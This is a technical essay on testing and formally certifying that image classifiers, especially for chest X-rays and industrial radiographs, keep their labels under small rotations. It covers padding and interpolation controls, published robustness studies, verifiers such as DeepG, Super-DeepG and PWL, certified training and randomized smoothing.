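Padding can alter pixels far from the corners. Rotating a square image by 10° leaves 7.3% of its pixels empty. If the average brightness was 0.50 and the software fills those pixels with black, the average drops to about 0.46. Many pipelines subtract the average brightness from every pixel, so the whole lung comes out slightly brighter. A real tilted scan has tissue or air in its corners and would not show this shift. The developer can repeat the test with mirrored borders, or compute the average from the original pixels alone. If the label changes with black corners but not with mirrored ones, the padding is the likely cause.

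To check for blur, the developer rotates the scan by 4° and then back by 4°, on a canvas large enough that nothing leaves the frame. The resulting copy is upright but has been interpolated twice. If the classifier's label changes on this copy, blur may have caused the original failure; if not, blur is an unlikely cause, since the copy is blurrier than the rotated scan was. Sensitivity to blur is still worth reporting, because patient movement during exposures also blurs scans.

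A quarter turn of a square image adds no blur or padding, so if the label changes at 90°, the orientation is the cause. For a classifier that will only ever receive upright chest X-rays, such a failure is a clue to how the classifier works, not a reason to reject it. Quarter turns also test the rotation code, because four in a row should return the original image exactly. In a square image 1,024 pixels wide, with pixels numbered from 0, the centre is at 511.5 on each axis. Code that rotates about 512 on both axes shifts a quarter-turned image by one pixel, which can itself change the label.

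Enlarging the canvas to prevent cropping can make the object smaller. Keremis and colleagues enlarged it to keep the whole rotated photograph in view. At 30° the canvas has to grow by a factor of 1.37, and if the software then shrinks it to the network's fixed input size, the object appears at 73% of its former size. At 90° and 180° the canvas stays the same size. Smaller objects may therefore explain some of the accuracy that their ten models lost at in-between angles and regained at quarter turns.

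A circular mask prevents both cropping and changing corners, because a disc fills the same area at every angle and its surroundings stay black. Jérémie and colleagues retrained a standard network on photographs masked in this way. The network labelled 82.5% of photographs correctly when they were upright and 37.4% when each was turned to its worst angle, so cropping and changing corners cannot explain the fall. The mask would be a poor choice for chest X-rays because it could hide the lower corners of the lungs.

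Rotating test images in software can also hide failures. Developers who train on digitally rotated copies usually leave black wedges in the corners, which show how far each image was rotated. A network could learn to rely on these wedges, and it would then pass a test that includes them but fail on a scan without wedges of a patient who was lying at an angle.

The developer should report both the raw number of label changes and the number that remain after the controls. A developer who decides case by case which failures to blame on the software can too easily excuse all of them.

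### What published tests found

In *Deep Learning Based Surface Classification of Functionalized Polymer Coatings*, Vaez, Shahbazi and colleagues (2025) tested their network, which identifies nine polymer coatings from microscope pictures of the stains that protein droplets leave as they dry. On roughly 720 test pictures, its average accuracy was 96% when the pictures were unrotated, 96% after a half turn and 95% after a quarter turn in either direction. They concluded that accuracy does not depend on the angle of rotation.

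The data support a narrower claim because quarter turns were the only rotations tested that were absent from the training pictures. During training, the software randomly flipped pictures left to right and top to bottom, each with a probability of 50%. Both flips together equal a half turn, so about a quarter of the training pictures were already upside down. The clockwise and counterclockwise half-turn tests gave identical results because the two rotations are the same. No test used an angle such as 10°, which needs interpolation.

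The software resized the pictures from 2,344 pixels wide and 1,878 high to 299 by 299. If it did so by squeezing them, a round stain came out about 25% taller than wide, and a quarter turn made it wider than tall. Turning the glass plate under the microscope would not do that. The loss of one percentage point, about seven pictures, after quarter turns may therefore reflect the squeezed shape more than the orientation. None of this applies to radiographs of castings or welds, where the defects are faint and the camera is an X-ray detector.

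Joham and colleagues tested a classifier for cartilage tumours on MRI scans from 104 patients with benign tumours and 23 with atypical tumours, which can turn malignant. The classifier uses radiomics, in which software measures texture, brightness and shape inside the outlined tumour and a statistical model classifies the measurements. For each scan, the team made five copies with added noise and a random rotation of up to 15° about one of three axes, only one of which would give an in-plane rotation. The AUROC on the original scans did not differ significantly from the average on the altered copies (p = 0.90).

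That p-value means a difference as large as the observed one would be common even if noise and rotation had no effect, but it does not show that they had none. With 23 atypical tumours, the 95% confidence interval for the original AUROC runs from 0.81 to 0.97, so the test could have missed a sizeable drop.

As with overall accuracy, the average can stay the same when gains for some patients offset losses for others, and the study doesn't report for how many patients the software's answer changed. The researchers also rotated the expert's tumour outlines along with the scans, so the software didn't have to find the tumour in a rotated image. Even without rotation, replacing the expert's outlines with the software's own reduced the number of atypical tumours caught from 20 of the 23 to 18.

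Accuracy averaged over a test set can stay nearly constant as the images rotate, even when many of them are misclassified at some angle. Jérémie and colleagues converted photographs to a format in which each row or column holds one direction from the centre, so rotating a photograph only shifts the converted image. A network trained on this format had an average accuracy of 77.4% on upright test photographs and at least 76.4% at every other angle. At each photograph's worst angle, however, accuracy was 55.4%. At least 22% of the photographs were therefore classified correctly when upright and wrongly at some other angle, but these errors occurred at different angles for different photographs, so the average hardly changed. A standard network's accuracy fell further, from 81.7% to 46.1%. The search for the worst angle covered large rotations, so the drop would be smaller within ±10°.

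Shu and colleagues did not count label changes in their chest X-ray experiment, but their results on upright images show that the choice of measure matters. After they equalised how common fluid in the lungs was, one classifier caught 82% of cases in the quarter of images whose features moved least under rotation and 68% in the quarter whose features moved most. AUROC, however, rose from 0.82 to 0.94. A developer who tracked only AUROC would have judged the rotation-sensitive images to be easier.

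Other recent robustness tests of medical classifiers do not include rotation. Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness on PathMNIST, a benchmark of 107,180 small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They tested six kinds of damage: defocus, motion blur, staining, colour saturation, pixelation and brightness. Rotation would have been an obvious addition, since tissue can lie on a slide at any angle. A network with 90.7% accuracy on clean images scored 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. A larger network was more accurate on clean images but only slightly better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

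*Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested four chest X-ray networks against noise, brightness, contrast and two kinds of deliberate attack, and found that AUROC fell by as much as 0.12. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used contrast changes and deliberate attacks on mammograms, chest X-rays and ultrasound. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray classifiers, the best entry's mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks diseased scans above healthy ones, fell from 0.585 to 0.529 when the organisers altered the test images. A developer cannot tell from one combined figure how much of the loss, if any, rotation caused. A supplier who calls a product "robust" based on tests like these may not have tested it on rotated images.

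### Between the grid angles

In a radiograph 1,024 pixels wide, even half-degree steps move a point at the middle of an edge by 4.5 pixels, and the test never checks the positions in between. Keeping that movement to one pixel takes 180 angles for a range of ±10°, and a label could still change between two of them.

Pei and colleagues built a system called VeriVis that can check every angle in a range when software rotates an image by moving each pixel and rounding to the nearest pixel position. A digital image has a limited number of these positions, so a tiny extra turn usually changes nothing. The image changes only when some pixel crosses the line halfway between two positions. VeriVis calculates all the angles at which this happens, sorts them and runs the classifier once for each distinct image. If the label is the same for all these images, it is the same for every angle in the range,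 regardless of how the classifier works.

The number of distinct rotated images is large but finite. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 95,496 angles for a 299 by 299 pixel image over a range of ±2°, but its results table gives that figure for 224 by 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299 by 299. A rough count supports the table. As the image turns through a small angle $\Delta$ in radians, a pixel at offset $(a, b)$ from the centre crosses about $(|a|+|b|)\Delta$ halfway lines. In an image $n$ pixels wide, $|a|+|b|$ averages $n/2$, so all $n^2$ pixels together make about $n^3\Delta/2$ crossings. Pixels a quarter turn apart cross at the same angles, so there are about $n^3\Delta/8$ distinct angles.

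| Picture width | Angles in the results table | Rough count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,370 | 8,700 |
| 224 | 95,496 | 98,100 |
| 299 | 225,552 | 233,300 |

Checking one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels on a laptop with a graphics card took about 12 minutes for the slowest of six standard classifiers. Across the six, between 5% and 27% of the distinct rotations within ±2° changed the top label. These are averages over only ten photographs per test, so one or two difficult pictures could account for much of them. The paper also reports verifying 31.7% of images on average, but that figure is for smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, not rotation.

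The number of pictures needed grows with the cube of the picture's width. By the same count, a radiograph 1,024 pixels wide needs about 45 million pictures for ±10°, which would take about four days per scan at the speed that classifier reached on small photographs. Shrinking the radiograph to 224 pixels before rotating it would cut the number to about 480,000 and the time to about an hour, but the result would then apply to rotation at the wrong point in the pipeline.

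The guarantee depends on rounding each position to the nearest pixel. Many image libraries interpolate by default, so each grey value changes gradually with the angle. If the software rounds those values to 256 levels, the number of distinct images is still finite but much larger. It is larger still with the 4,096 or more levels that X-ray detectors commonly record. If the software passes unrounded values to the network, almost every angle gives a slightly different image, so listing them all is impractical.

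## Proving that no angle in a range changes the output

A formal verifier describes a set of images certain to contain every rotated copy of the scan, instead of listing the copies one by one. It then tries to prove that the classifier labels every image in the set correctly.

### The condition to prove

The margin $m(g_x(\theta))$ has to stay positive at every angle from $\underline\theta$ to $\overline\theta$. Computing its minimum exactly is usually too hard, so the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound instead. If that bound is positive, the scan has a certificate.

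A verifier that bounds each class's score separately can fail to certify a classifier that is robust. Cohen and colleagues write the condition as the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of each rival. Suppose that, as a scan rotates, the correct class's score falls from 2.0 to 1.2 while its rival's falls from 1.4 to 0.6. The margin is 0.6 throughout, but the separate bounds give 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, which doesn't prove that the correct class stays ahead. Batten and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the difference between the two scores.

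For a product that raises an alert when the disease score exceeds a threshold, the verifier can bound the score itself. If the threshold is 0.5 and the verifier proves that the score stays between 0.62 and 0.81 at every angle in the range, no rotation within that range can cancel the alert. The same bounds prove that the score varies by no more than 0.19.

### Boxes and lines

The simplest way to enclose the rotated images is with a box, which gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value over the range of angles. The pixel in the earlier interpolation example is 0.2 when the scan is upright and about 0.62 after a 4° turn, so its box runs from 0.2 to about 0.62.

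Now suppose that a second pixel falls from 0.62 to 0.2 during the same turn, and that the two values add up to 0.82 at every angle. The box does not capture this relationship, so it also contains an image in which both pixels are 0.2, which no rotation produces. If the classifier's margin is the sum of the two pixels minus 0.7, the true margin is always 0.12, but the box gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3.

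Lines preserve the connection. For each pixel, the verifier finds one line below its value and one above it, both depending on the angle:

$$\underline{A}\,\theta + \underline{B} \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{A}\,\theta + \overline{B}.$$

In the example, the first pixel is very nearly $0.2 + 0.105\,\theta$ and the second is very nearly $0.62 - 0.105\,\theta$, with $\theta$ in degrees. When the verifier adds them, the angle cancels and the sum is 0.82, which gives the true margin of 0.12.

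Most pixels do not follow a line this closely. As the scan turns, the sampling point moves from one group of four original pixels to the next, and the slope of the pixel's value can change abruptly at each crossing. Over a wide range of angles, the value may rise and fall several times, leaving a lot of empty space between the two lines.

### Finding lines that hold at every angle

Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced the verifier DeepG in 2019 to compute such lines. It first rotates the scan to several sample angles and records each pixel's value at each angle. For each pixel, it then fits one line below all the recorded values and one above them, each with the smallest possible average gap. The pixel's value may still cross these lines between the sample angles.

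DeepG therefore calculates a limit $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle. If the gap is 0.03 at one angle and changes by at most 0.1 per degree, it is at least 0.01 everywhere within 0.2° of that angle.

Finally, DeepG shifts each line until it holds at every angle. To find how far to shift it, DeepG divides the range into pieces, measures the gap at the middle of each piece, and uses $L$ to work out how low the gap could fall elsewhere in that piece. It keeps dividing the piece where the gap could be lowest until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

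Super-DeepG, the verifier that Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces this repeated division with $N$ equal pieces that a graphics card can process together. If $r(\theta_i)$ is the gap between the pixel's value and its lower line at the middle of piece $i$, the correction added to that line is

$$\delta = \min_i r(\theta_i) - \frac{L\,(\overline\theta - \underline\theta)}{2N}.$$

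Every angle is within half a piece of the nearest midpoint, and half a piece is the range divided by $2N$. With $L = 0.105$ per degree and a range of 4°, the second term is 0.0525 for $N = 4$ and 0.00525 for $N = 40$.

In the two-pixel example the lines fit almost perfectly, but suppose the verifier can prove only that each gap changes by at most 0.105 per degree. With $N = 4$, it lowers both lines by 0.0525, so the bound on the margin falls from 0.12 to 0.015, which is barely enough to prove robustness. With $N = 40$, the bound is 0.1095.

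Cohen and colleagues also speed up the fitting by proving that the best line touches at least one recorded value. The program can therefore try the candidate lines through each value and keep the best, instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. Ten sample angles worked about as well as a thousand. For handwritten digits, their largest $L$ was 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree. With a range of 1° and 247 pieces, the correction is about 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

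Batten and colleagues' method, PWL (for "piecewise linear"), uses two lines where DeepG uses one. The lower bound at each angle is whichever of two lower lines is higher there, so it can follow a bend. The method works best when the pixel's value has a single sharp bend. If the value rises and falls many times, the two lines are nearly parallel, and the second adds little.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) rewrote PWL as part of their study of camera movement, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. Their version uses two lines on each side and processes pixels in parallel. On small colour photographs, it cut the average time to compute the bounds from 910 to 99 seconds per image for 5° rotations, but only from 891 to 531 seconds for 20° rotations. The second line reduced the enclosed area by at most 7%.

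### From pixel bounds to a bound on the margin

The verifier still has to carry the pixel bounds through every layer of the network. Interval propagation, the fastest method, computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and its highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the result lies between 0 and 1.1. Interval propagation takes little more work than running the network twice, but it ignores how the neurons' values depend on one another, just as a box ignores how pixel values do. This can make the bounds wider than necessary, and the extra width usually grows from layer to layer.

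CROWN, which Super-DeepG uses, bounds values with lines instead of intervals. Adding and multiplying by fixed weights turns lines into other lines, so those steps add no error. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero does. Suppose a neuron's input can lie anywhere from −1 to 3. Its output is zero for negative inputs and equals the input otherwise. CROWN encloses this output between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3, so at an input of zero it allows an output of 0.75, although the real output is zero. Every neuron whose input could be either negative or positive adds some error of this kind.

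CROWN then works backwards from the scores to express the margin's lower bound in terms of the pixels. Super-DeepG makes the rotation the network's first layer, so the calculation can continue back past the pixels to a single input, the angle.

Mixed-integer solving removes the error from these neurons. The solver gives each one an on/off variable and checks both cases, so its answer is exact for the set of images enclosed by the pixel bounds. Thirty such neurons have over a billion on/off combinations, but a good solver can rule out most of them in large groups. Batten and colleagues used this method with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They tested a small convolutional network on 50 handwritten digits rotated by up to 10°, and certified 20% of them with single lines and 48% with PWL. The solver ran out of time on nearly all the others.

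Splitting the range into sub-intervals can help with any of these methods. In the two-pixel example, one box over the full 4° failed to prove robustness, but four boxes covering 1° each succeed. Over any 1° sub-interval, each pixel varies by only 0.105, so the sum is at least 0.715 and the margin at least 0.015. For Cohen and colleagues' digits, reducing the sub-intervals from 6° to 1° raised the certified fraction from 86% to 98%, whereas increasing $N$ a hundredfold made little difference.

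The verifier has to succeed on every sub-interval to certify the full range. If it fails only on the one from 7° to 8°, the developer still has a proof for the rest of the range and knows where to test more closely. However, each sub-interval needs its own run, so Batten and colleagues preferred bounds that stay tighter across wider sub-intervals.

### Results on small images

Cohen and colleagues tested Super-DeepG on the first 100 test images of three benchmarks. TinyImageNet consists of photographs 64 pixels wide in 200 classes.

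| Images | Range | Correct when upright | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 s |

The share of images that the network classifies correctly at every angle must lie between the certified fraction and the upright accuracy. These are equal for the digits, so we know for each of the 100 images whether the network classifies it correctly at every angle. The share is between 65% and 74% for CIFAR-10 and between 18% and 59% for TinyImageNet. The percentages also have sampling error, since 65 certificates in 100 images are consistent with a true certified fraction of about 55% to 74%.

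On the digits, DeepG reached the same 98% but took 210.72 seconds per image, over 500 times as long as Super-DeepG. Some of that difference comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU.

The CIFAR-10 timings are harder to interpret. With matched settings, Cohen and colleagues measured 2,390 seconds for DeepG and 7.58 for Super-DeepG, making Super-DeepG 315 times faster. However, *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* reports 78 seconds for DeepG on the same ±10° task, with the same certified fraction of 65%, which would make Super-DeepG only about ten times faster. Cohen and colleagues say their processor and software set-up made DeepG slower than in its original paper.

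PWL gives tighter bounds than Super-DeepG when both use the same sub-intervals. In Cohen and colleagues' comparison on digits with 6° sub-intervals, PWL certified 91 of the 98 correctly classified images and Super-DeepG certified 86. With 1° sub-intervals, Super-DeepG certified all 98 in 0.40 seconds each, compared with 28.3 seconds for PWL's published result.

The two methods were not compared directly. Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL because of a solver it depends on, so there is no PWL result for 1° sub-intervals, and PWL's published timing comes from a machine without a graphics card. The papers also give different widths for the ten sub-intervals. Batten and colleagues describe 3° each, which covers 30°, while Cohen and colleagues assume 6° each, which covers the full 60° from −30° to +30°.

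Part of PWL's advantage over DeepG also comes from the solver. DeepG certified 54.2% of photographs against small rotations combined with small shears. Batten and colleagues certified 65.0% with single lines and their mixed-integer solver, and 66.0% after adding the second line. Developers choosing a verifier should therefore compare complete systems on their own classifier, since tighter pixel bounds may matter less than the method that carries them through the network.

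### Training a network to be easier to verify

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* pairs a fast but loose verifier with a network trained to suit it. The verifier, called FGV, applies interval arithmetic to the rotation formula. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the size of the image but not on its contents, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the nonzero ones.

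During training, the program picks a random angle $\theta$ for each batch of images and a small interval around it, from $\theta - \nu$ to $\theta + \nu$. It then minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(g_x(\theta)),c\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(g_x([\theta-\nu,\theta+\nu])),c\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual training loss, and $\hat f$ gives the worst scores that FGV cannot rule out (the lowest for the correct class and the highest for all the others). The first term rewards correct answers on rotated images, and the second rewards weights that keep the intervals narrow. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

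For CIFAR-10 and rotations of ±10°, the resulting network was 80.5% accurate on upright images, and FGV certified 63.2% of all 10,000 test images. On the 100 images used for DeepG, FGV certified 65%, the same share DeepG certified on its own network. DeepG's network was only 71.2% accurate on the full test set, so the training improved accuracy and verification speed but not the certified fraction.

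FGV certifies far fewer images on a network that was not trained for it. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV certified 6% of images with sub-intervals of 0.002°, 19% with 0.0002° and 23% with 0.00002°. With sub-intervals of 0.000002°, it still certified 23%, and the time rose to 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% on the same network with sub-intervals of 1°.

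A likely reason for the gap is that an ordinary network often subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. If two neurons both rise from 10 to 11 as the image turns, their difference stays at zero, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. Training with FGV penalises weights that create such wide intervals.

This doesn't fully explain why FGV stopped improving at 23%. As a sub-interval shrinks, its box shrinks towards a single image, so in exact arithmetic FGV should eventually certify every image that is classified correctly throughout the range. Rounding error could interfere when sub-intervals are 0.000002° wide, since a rotation that small moves a pixel at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image by about half a millionth of a pixel. But FGV also stopped improving on the digits, at 70%, with sub-intervals more than a hundred times wider. A difference in how the two programs prepare the images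 could also be the cause, but the published results are not enough to tell.

Networks trained for certification can also have low accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a convolutional network trained this way was 26.0% accurate on upright images, and FGV certified 13.1% of images for ±5°. The TinyImageNet network in Cohen and colleagues' test, which had no special training for rotation, had 59% accuracy and an 18% certified fraction. No hospital would accept such a loss of accuracy for a certificate, though the comparison is rough because the networks and the number of test images differ.

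The approach worked better for a network that predicts a car's steering angle from 200×66-pixel images. After ordinary training, the certified range of predictions under ±2° rotations was 180° wide, which excludes no steering angle. Certified training narrowed it to 5.43° on average. The network's average error was then 5.36°, compared with 6.07° after ordinary training and 4.85° after training with a standard technique against overfitting. A developer could use the same kind of training to bound a disease score under rotation.

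### When the verifier finds no proof

A scan without a certificate may still keep its label at every angle. Batten and colleagues tested a small two-layer network on 50 digits rotated by up to 5°. With single lines, the solver certified 26% of the digits and found counterexamples for the other 74%. With PWL's tighter bounds, it certified 28% and found counterexamples for 72%, so at least one digit with a counterexample under single lines does keep its label throughout the range.

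At least one digit therefore had a counterexample under the looser bounds and a certificate under the tighter ones. If the software was correct, that counterexample was an image within the looser bounds that no rotation could produce. The solver is complete for all images within the bounds, but some of those are not rotated copies, so a developer has to find an angle at which the label changes before reporting a failure.

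A verifier can also run out of time before it reaches a result. Durand and colleagues certified none of 100 road-sign images for in-plane rotations of 0° to 5°. Across that test and five others with different camera movements, the verifier ran out of time in 178 of 600 cases. The remaining cases show that the network isn't robust only if their counterexamples correspond to real camera movements.

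The results should give separate counts for certified scans, scans that change label at a confirmed angle, and undecided scans. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 upright scans correctly. The verifier certifies 60 of those, and testing a dense grid of angles finds errors in 18 of the other 30. The remaining 12 are undecided, so between 60% and 72% of all 100 scans stay correct at every angle in the range. Testing more angles can lower the 72% by finding more errors, and a tighter verifier can raise the 60% by certifying more scans.

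Another group of methods searches for the smallest margin without enclosing the pixels. If the margin is known to change by at most 2 per degree and a developer tests every 0.5°, every angle is within 0.25° of a tested one, so its margin can be at most 0.5 lower. Tested margins of at least 0.7 would then prove robustness. For a deep network, however, a provable limit on how fast the margin changes is often too large to be useful.

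*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) describes GeoRobust, a search method that does not require a value for this limit. It tests the centre of each region of possible transformations, then divides the regions most likely to contain the smallest margin. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) estimate a similar limit during the search. On ImageNet photographs, their method handles networks with up to 152 layers, far larger than those in the tests above.

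If the estimate is wrong, the search may miss the angle with the smallest margin and wrongly report an image as robust. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio identify conditions under which this cannot happen, and they found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks even when those conditions did not hold. A developer can call the result a proof only after showing that the conditions hold for the classifier in question. Without that, the developer can claim only that a thorough search found no failure.

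### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to only one scan. If a verifier certifies 65 of 100 archived scans, it has proved nothing about the next patient's scan. However, if the 100 scans are a random sample, the developer can use them to estimate what share of future scans could be certified.

If the verifier is fast enough, it can also run on each new scan during use. The correct diagnosis is not yet known at that point, so the certificate can show only that the predicted label stays the same at every angle in the range, which can also be true when the classifier has missed a pneumonia.

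*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) concerns a more ambitious guarantee, one that does not depend on a particular image. Such a guarantee has to exclude some images. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if it can predict both "cracked" and "intact", some possible images lie on the border between them, where a tiny change can switch the label. A global guarantee might therefore be that rotation never changes the label of any image whose margin exceeds 2. A hospital could check the margin of each new scan almost instantly, but the proof would be much harder because it has to cover every possible arrangement of pixels, including countless images that look nothing like a scan.

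The certificate also depends on every processing step the verifier included. A proof for bilinear interpolation with black corners does not cover another interpolation method or mirrored corners. Durand and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 images under a small sideways turn of the camera and certified 34% with black padding and 42% with mirrored padding. That turn changes the perspective, so the size of the padding effect may differ for in-plane rotation.

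The proof can include preprocessing if the verifier can bound it. Shrinking an image by averaging pixels is easy to include because it only multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds them. Capping brightness at a limit is also manageable because its graph is a straight line with one bend, much like that of replacing negative numbers with zero. Contrast adjustment that ranks all the pixels by brightness is much harder. If the developer verifies only the network without this adjustment, the certificate covers rotations of the adjusted scan, but a real tilt happens before the adjustment.

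Rounding can invalidate a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic. Computers store most numbers approximately, and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so adding 1, then 16,777,216, then −16,777,216 gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first and then 1 gives 1. A verifier could therefore compute a lower bound of +0.000001 for a margin whose true minimum is slightly negative. The hospital's computer may also add numbers in a different order from the verifier's.

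A verifier should round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding errors can only make the result more cautious. The certified margin must also exceed an upper limit on the deployed network's rounding error. Requiring a margin of at least 0.001 instead of zero is a sensible precaution, but it is not a proof unless someone has shown that the total error is smaller. Rounding can also leave some angles unchecked. One degree is about 0.01745 radian, so a program that rounded this to 0.017 when setting the width of each sub-interval would miss 2.6% of the range.

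### Medical scans and industrial radiographs

Published results for the rotation verifiers above cover digits, photographs, road signs and driving scenes, but not medical scans or radiographs of manufactured parts. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* and Durand and colleagues' paper both mention medicine as a reason to want such guarantees, but neither tests a medical classifier. *Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing* (2019) contains no rotation proof, but notes that formal verification is much harder for neural networks than for some traditional models, and that researchers had mostly studied deliberate attacks instead.

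By a rough calculation, size alone would make a scan 512 pixels wide and high need about 4,096 times as much computation as a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide. The scan has 256 times as many pixels, and its edge moves 16 times as far per degree, so sub-intervals have to be 16 times narrower to keep the movement the same. Super-DeepG took 1.90 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ±10°, so it would take about 2.2 hours per scan, or 27 days for 300 patients on one graphics card.

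This estimate is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the network has the same layers, that time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, that the card has enough memory, and that equal pixel movements give equally tight bounds. Starting from the TinyImageNet result gives about one hour per scan for ±10°, but only 18% of the TinyImageNet images received a certificate. Greyscale scans would need less computation because they have one value per pixel instead of three. But the full version of CROWN computes separate bounds for every neuron, so its running time can grow much faster than the number of pixels. In the worst case, time grows as the square of the number of pixels, and one scan would take over three weeks.

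A medical classifier would probably also be a deeper network, so the bounds would have more layers in which to widen. A developer could spend hours on each scan and still certify few of them. Shrinking the scans to 64 pixels would make the calculation feasible, but might erase the fine crack or small collapsed lung that the classifier is supposed to find.

Factory inspection is an easier place to start. If a fixture limits a part's rotation to 1.1° either way, the same calculation gives about 14 minutes for a 512-pixel image instead of 2.2 hours. If defects can occur only in one small area, such as a weld, a small network may need only a 64-pixel crop at full resolution. The crop must stay fixed while the part turns beneath it, and the proof must use the part's actual centre of rotation, which may lie well outside the crop. A weld 300 pixels from that centre moves 5.2 pixels per degree, even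 though the crop is small.

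## Guarantees for networks too large for exact proof

A verifier that carries bounds through every layer becomes slower and looser as the network grows. Other methods only run the network on many altered copies of a scan and look at the outputs, so extra layers make them slower but do not loosen the result. The best known, randomized smoothing, replaces the classifier's single answer with a majority vote over the copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that randomized smoothing works with any classifier without modification. But the guarantee holds at a stated confidence rather than with certainty, and it applies to the vote, not to the original classifier.

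### From a vote share to an angle

For rotation, software turns the scan by many random angles, runs the original classifier on each copy and outputs the most common label. The angles follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the share of copies given the most common label determines how far the scan can turn before the output could change.

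Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly turned copy gets the label $c$. If the scan has already turned by $\gamma$ when it reaches the software, the copies' angles centre on $\gamma$ instead of zero. The proof has to assume the worst pattern of right and wrong answers that is compatible with $p$. For a positive $\gamma$, the worst pattern is one where the classifier answers $c$ at every angle below some cut-off and never above it, because the turn then pushes the most copies past the cut-off. The cut-off must lie at $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. After the turn, the probability of $c$ is at least

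$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, so $c$ keeps its majority, for every turn in either direction smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The software estimates a lower bound on $p$ from the votes, since the exact value is unknown. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the value of $p$ for which $p^{1000} = 0.001$, or about 0.993. The inverse normal function of this value is 2.46, so with $\sigma = 10°$ the radius is about 24.6°. Ten thousand unanimous votes would raise the radius only to 32°. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the radius drops to about 11°. The software should choose the label from a separate first batch of copies, because choosing the label and counting its votes in the same batch overstates the confidence.

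A larger $\sigma$ lowers the vote share needed to certify a given range, but it also turns more copies well beyond that range. To certify ±10°, a vote with $\sigma = 10°$ needs a share of 84%, and about 32% of its copies are turned by more than 10°. With $\sigma = 5°$, the vote needs a share of 98%, but fewer than 5% of its copies are turned that far. Large turns can also push evidence out of the frame. With $\sigma = 10°$, about three quarters of the copies would lack the side marker in the earlier example.

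If a product raises alerts, the software can apply the alert threshold to each copy and count the votes for "alert" and "no alert". The certificate then covers the decision that staff act on, but not how much the score changes.

Voting over rotated copies of an image can improve accuracy even without a valid certificate. Fischer and colleagues rotated each test image by 100 random angles within ±30° and kept the version with the highest loss. On the resulting CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary classifier was 26% accurate, while a vote over 1,000 rotated copies of each image was 85% accurate. On ImageNet, voting raised accuracy from 56% to 76%. The test used the same images for both methods, apparently chosen to fool the ordinary classifier, so voting may be less accurate at angles that were not tested.

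### Why two digital turns do not equal one

The derivation assumes that rotating a scan by $\gamma$ and then by $\beta$ gives the same picture as rotating it once by $\beta + \gamma$, which is not true on a pixel grid. Suppose a bright crack, one pixel wide, runs outward from the centre of a picture along a row of pixels. At a point 57 pixels from the centre, a 1° rotation moves the crack to the next row at full brightness. Two 0.5° rotations instead spread it over three rows, at a quarter, a half and a quarter of its original brightness.

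Rotating an image by 10° also crops its corners, and rotating it back fills them with padding instead of restoring them.

If software rotates a scan and the deployed classifier then rotates it again to collect votes, the original classifier receives images that the proof does not cover. The 24.6° radius therefore does not yet certify robustness for digitally rotated scans.

### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

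Fischer and colleagues treat the difference between a twice-rotated and a once-rotated copy as a small change to the pixels. They measure it by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A distance of 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 photograph could mean that one value changed by 0.55 or that all 3,072 values changed by about 0.01. If the distance never exceeds some bound $E$, the proof works again, provided that no pixel change of size up to $E$ alters the classifier's answer for any copy.

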